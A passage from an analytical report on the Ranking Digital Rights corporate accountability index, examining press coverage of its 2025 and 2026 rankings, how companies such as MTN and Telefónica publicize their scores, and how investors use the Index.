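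| A federal privacy law | Whether companies explain how they collect, use and share personal data | Whether limits on data collection would reduce misinformation |
| Reform of corporate governance | Whether companies disclose oversight of human rights risks | Whether better oversight changes what companies do |

Timing was also a limit, because RDR did not release the 2020 Index, its first with indicators on algorithms and targeted advertising, until February 2021, nine months after the second report. Earlier editions could document poor disclosure about personal data but were less suited to an argument about how algorithms select content.

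In both reports, RDR uses its own research, so they show what it wanted from Congress but not what lawmakers took from it. A law that resembles RDR's recommendations is not enough to prove influence either. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, for instance, requires the largest platforms to maintain public archives of the advertisements they carry. That fits RDR's call for transparency in advertising, but other groups had campaigned for such archives, and Facebook had opened one for political advertisements in 2018. Crediting RDR with such a provision would require a legislative document that cites it on that point, a draft that changed after it commented, or an account from someone who worked on the text.

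## Press coverage of the rankings and their use by companies and investors

RDR's two latest rankings have received little news coverage. Much of what appeared in 2026 repeats a press release from MTN, a South African telecom operator that came second. Investors have used the Index more steadily, and some have described how it helps them question the companies they own shares in.

### The 2025 and 2026 results

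Microsoft led the 14 companies in the 2025 Big Tech Edition with 50 points, the same total as in 2022. It took first place because X, the previous leader, fell to seventh in the largest decline RDR had recorded. Telefónica led the 12 operators in the 2026 Telco Giants Edition with 57 points, well ahead of the rest, and Ooredoo came last with 14. The average was 34, up from 29 in 2022.

| | 2025 Big Tech Edition | 2026 Telco Giants Edition |
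|---|---|---|
| Top three | Microsoft 50, Alphabet 49, Meta 47 | Telefónica 57, MTN 42, América Móvil 41 |
| Improved since 2022 | 10 of the 13 companies ranked both times | 9 of 12 |
| Government demands | Half the companies publish no figures on demands for user data | Only three publish figures on orders to block websites or accounts |
| Targeted advertising | No company earned more than half the points | Telefónica did best, with 40% |
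| Use of personal data to develop AI | RDR found no way for users to opt out | No operator discloses whether customers can opt out |

Telecom operators have been quicker to publish AI principles than to explain how they apply them. According to Ranking Digital Rights, 11 of the 12 operators had at least basic principles by 2026, but only six said they assessed how their AI or algorithmic systems affect human rights. Altiorem, an online research library for investors, notes in its summary of the results that the average score for algorithmic transparency was 15%. Even Telefónica scored only 43%.

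RDR's press releases are less precise than its detailed findings. In 2025 the World Benchmarking Alliance, then RDR's host, announced that companies were training AI models on people's data "with no way for users to opt out". RDR could establish only that it had found no opt-out in the companies' policies. Ranking Digital Rights' *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps* (2026) refers to "only few firms" among telecom operators that gave concrete information about AI oversight, development policies or opt-outs. A reporter could take this to mean that some operators had explained how to opt out, when none had.

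According to the 2025 release, two companies' scores fell, but the more detailed comparison by Ranking Digital Rights lists three: X, Apple and VK. A group of investors repeated the lower figure in its own release two days later.

### What journalists took from the rankings

Global Voices, an international news site that Rebecca MacKinnon co-founded, published two of the more detailed articles on the 2025 edition. MacKinnon is also connected to Ranking Digital Rights, so this coverage is less independent than it looks.

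Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* (2025) closely follows RDR's executive summary and includes no comment from the companies. It focuses on stalled progress, opaque advertising and the decline of X, and does not mention that Microsoft ranked first. It mostly keeps to what companies disclose, and links to Global Voices' own reporting on fact-checking in Africa and Indonesia.

The second, Global Voices' *Global digital rights report reveals unexpected boost in transparency* (2025), makes more use of the data by drawing on the scorecards of four Chinese companies. It also cites Citizen Lab tests that found security flaws in keyboard software from Baidu and Tencent.

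But the article treats disclosure as conduct when it says that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, widely respects freedom of expression. It then describes the company as more committed to privacy than to expression, although ByteDance scored higher on expression (54) than on privacy (46).

Kalkine Media's *2025 Ranking Digital Rights Index shows stagnation from Big Tech* (2025) reproduces the press release, which a distribution service supplied. It may have brought the findings to more readers, but it does not show that a journalist examined them.

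In June 2026 RDR told the press that operators had become less transparent about network shutdowns and government censorship demands. MTN (2026) issued a press release about its second place in the Index, and several outlets repeated the company's account. ITWeb Africa's *MTN achieves digital-rights milestone* includes MTN's explanation that the Index assesses policies and public disclosures, but quotes nobody outside the company. The Telecoms Chamber, an industry body, reproduced the release on its website as *MTN Ranks Second Globally in Digital Rights Index*.

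Ajao (2026), in *MTN ranks second worldwide on digital rights index*, opens by calling MTN "the second-best company in the world for protecting digital rights". But RDR compared only 12 telecom operators, and it scored their disclosures rather than their protection of users. Ajao later explains what the Index covers and points out that 42 out of 100 is a low score for second place. Neither Ajao nor ITWeb Africa reports RDR's findings on shutdowns or AI.

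Telecompaper's *MTN, America Movil move up in telco digital rights benchmark* gives the scores of all three leaders but dates the previous ranking to "last year" instead of 2022.

Some of the June results had also been public since January, when the World Benchmarking Alliance published telecom scores and Telefónica (2026) advertised its 57 points.

The first edition, in 2015, attracted more independent reporting. AFP's headline, *Digital titans fail on privacy, data protection, survey says* (2015), presented a finding about disclosure as one about protection. But further down, AFP explained that most companies told users too little about how they handled personal information, and that laws prevented some from doing better on certain questions.

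Hackett (2015), in the *Fortune* article *Tech Titans Score Abysmally On Data-Privacy Rights*, noted that Vodafone, the highest-ranked telecom operator, had admitted a week earlier that a breach had exposed the data of nearly 2,000 customers. Hackett also noted that Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company, chaired the board of New America, which housed RDR when RDR ranked Google first. The connection does not show that Schmidt influenced the result, but readers could reasonably want to know about it.

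Ownership came up again in coverage of the 2020 edition. Xue's *South China Morning Post* article, *Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent rank low in protecting digital rights*, told readers that Alibaba owned the newspaper. The headline added that the low ranks were "not all their fault", which reflects RDR's point that Chinese law forces platforms to censor and monitor users.

Kogen's interviewees had wanted RDR to highlight the stories in its data. In 2026, a ranked company with a good result, rather than RDR, highlighted a story that was favorable to the company.

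### Why a high rank can coexist with reported harm

RDR ranked Microsoft first in April 2025. The executive summary of that ranking also stated that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had developed tools for war and that their cloud services had powered military campaigns. In August 2025, the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

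Microsoft replied that it had not known of any such surveillance and commissioned an outside review. In September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services. He said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

The ranking and the reporting can both be accurate, because RDR scores what companies disclose rather than how they act. Its questions about government demands also concern a company's own users. In this case, Microsoft's customer was the military, and the people whose calls the military recorded had no Microsoft account with terms that RDR could assess.

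The reports are more relevant to Microsoft's governance score of 59, because that category covers human rights due diligence. RDR can credit a company for describing how it assesses risks, but can't tell whether the assessment would catch a case like this one.

MTN is another example, though with a longer gap between the alleged conduct and the rank. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *MTN did not respond to allegations* records a claim that MTN had helped governments violate human rights, including through at least eight internet shutdowns in 2019. Despite its title, the page includes a statement in which MTN cites its human rights policy, staff training and work with RDR.

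MTN's second place in 2026 reflects policies in force on 31 August 2025, so it is not evidence for or against a claim about 2019. New shutdowns would not necessarily lower MTN's score. RDR credits the company for promising to notify users affected by a shutdown and for publishing some figures on its compliance with shutdown orders, but an operator could do both while carrying out every order it received. MTN came second overall without committing to resist shutdown orders it considers inappropriate. Only Telefónica, Telenor and Vodafone made that commitment.

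### How companies use their results

Companies can choose the comparison that flatters them most. In June 2026, MTN announced that it ranked "second globally" without mentioning that RDR had compared only 12 operators. Elsewhere, MTN reports that the same score of 42 placed it eighth among 26 companies, because the World Benchmarking Alliance had listed platforms and operators together.

Telefónica came first on both lists, and advertises its 2026 telecom rank on its *Human Rights* web page. In January, it also said it led in the "broad scope" of its human rights impact assessments. But Ranking Digital Rights' *Telecommunications companies* (2026) reports that the company had become less transparent about those assessments since 2022, and had stopped employing a specialist firm to carry them out. Telefónica may still have disclosed more than its competitors, but its release did not mention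 that its own disclosure had worsened.

Some companies also use RDR's standards to decide what to publish. According to Ranking Digital Rights, MTN's first transparency report names RDR as a key source of the reporting standards that guided it. In a statement to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, MTN also mentioned working closely with RDR and promised to publish the report soon. This supports a connection but does not show which parts of the report, if any, followed RDR's indicators.

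Other groups besides RDR also pressed MTN. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society groups call on MTN to improve policies & practice* describes an open letter and a newspaper article in which campaigners asked the company to improve its record on privacy, expression and transparency. RDR may have influenced the form of the report more than the decision to publish one.

RDR also says that Telefónica carried out all three recommendations from its 2019 report card. Geert Paemen, a sustainability director at Telefónica, says in an endorsement on RDR's website that RDR "helps us a lot in improving our policies and management systems". This is more specific evidence of RDR's influence than a rising score, which can have other causes. For example, the World Benchmarking Alliance attributes the gains of Chinese platforms in 2025 to a government crackdown and pressure from international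 investors. RDR suggests that EU rules on sustainability reporting may have encouraged telecom operators to improve their disclosure on governance.

### How investors use the Index

The Investor Alliance for Human Rights, a coalition of funds that presses companies on human rights, has organised two statements in support of the Index. In January 2019, 49 investors sent the first to the 22 companies then in the ranking. The investors together managed US$700 billion, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investors representing USD700B in assets call out ICT companies* (2019).

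New America's *Ranking Digital Rights Corporate Accountability Index To Ensure Respect* (2019) said that these investors already relied on the Index for investment decisions and discussions with companies. However, the statement they signed, the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Investor Statement on Corporate Accountability for Digital Rights* (2018), says only that signatories "will endeavor to" refer to RDR's data and indicators, comment on its method, and urge companies to take part in its research. The signatures are therefore good evidence of support, but they do not prove that all 49 investors were using the data.

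The Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Investor Statement on Corporate Accountability for Digital Rights* (2021) states that its signatories "use RDR data, analysis, and indicators" in investment decisions, talks with companies and work on public policy. By October 2021 it had 176 signatories with more than US$9.2 trillion under management, and they sent it to all 26 ranked companies. That sum is everything the signatories manage, not the amount they moved because of RDR's findings.

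Individual investors mostly describe using the Index for engagement, meaning talks in which shareholders press a company to change. Danielle Essink of the asset manager Robeco called it a key resource for assessing companies in the firm's work on data privacy since 2016. In the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Citing New Evidence of Backsliding by Tech Companies, Investors Reiterate Call* (2025), Anna Warberg of the ethics council for Sweden's national pension funds says the council has coordinated a group of investors in talks with large technology companies since 2023 and uses the Index to assess their progress.

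The evidence that investors buy or sell shares because of RDR is weaker. RDR says the Index has informed investment decisions at two fund companies, Domini and Calvert, but does not describe the decisions. It also lists Goldman Sachs and Fidelity among firms that requested conversations or presentations, which shows interest but not necessarily use.

Investors can also put a resolution to a vote at a company's annual meeting. RDR reports that the investment firm Arjuna Capital cited RDR's research in one such resolution, and that other investors cited it in an open letter to Facebook. RDR does not say which company received Arjuna's resolution, in what year, or which finding it cited, so it is unclear how important the research was to the resolution.

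RDR describes several other resolutions from 2018 and 2019 as "consistent with" its standards, which is a weaker claim than saying they cite RDR. Even a resolution that draws heavily on RDR may have little chance of passing because, according to RDR, executives and other insiders at some large platforms can veto proposals from the remaining shareholders.
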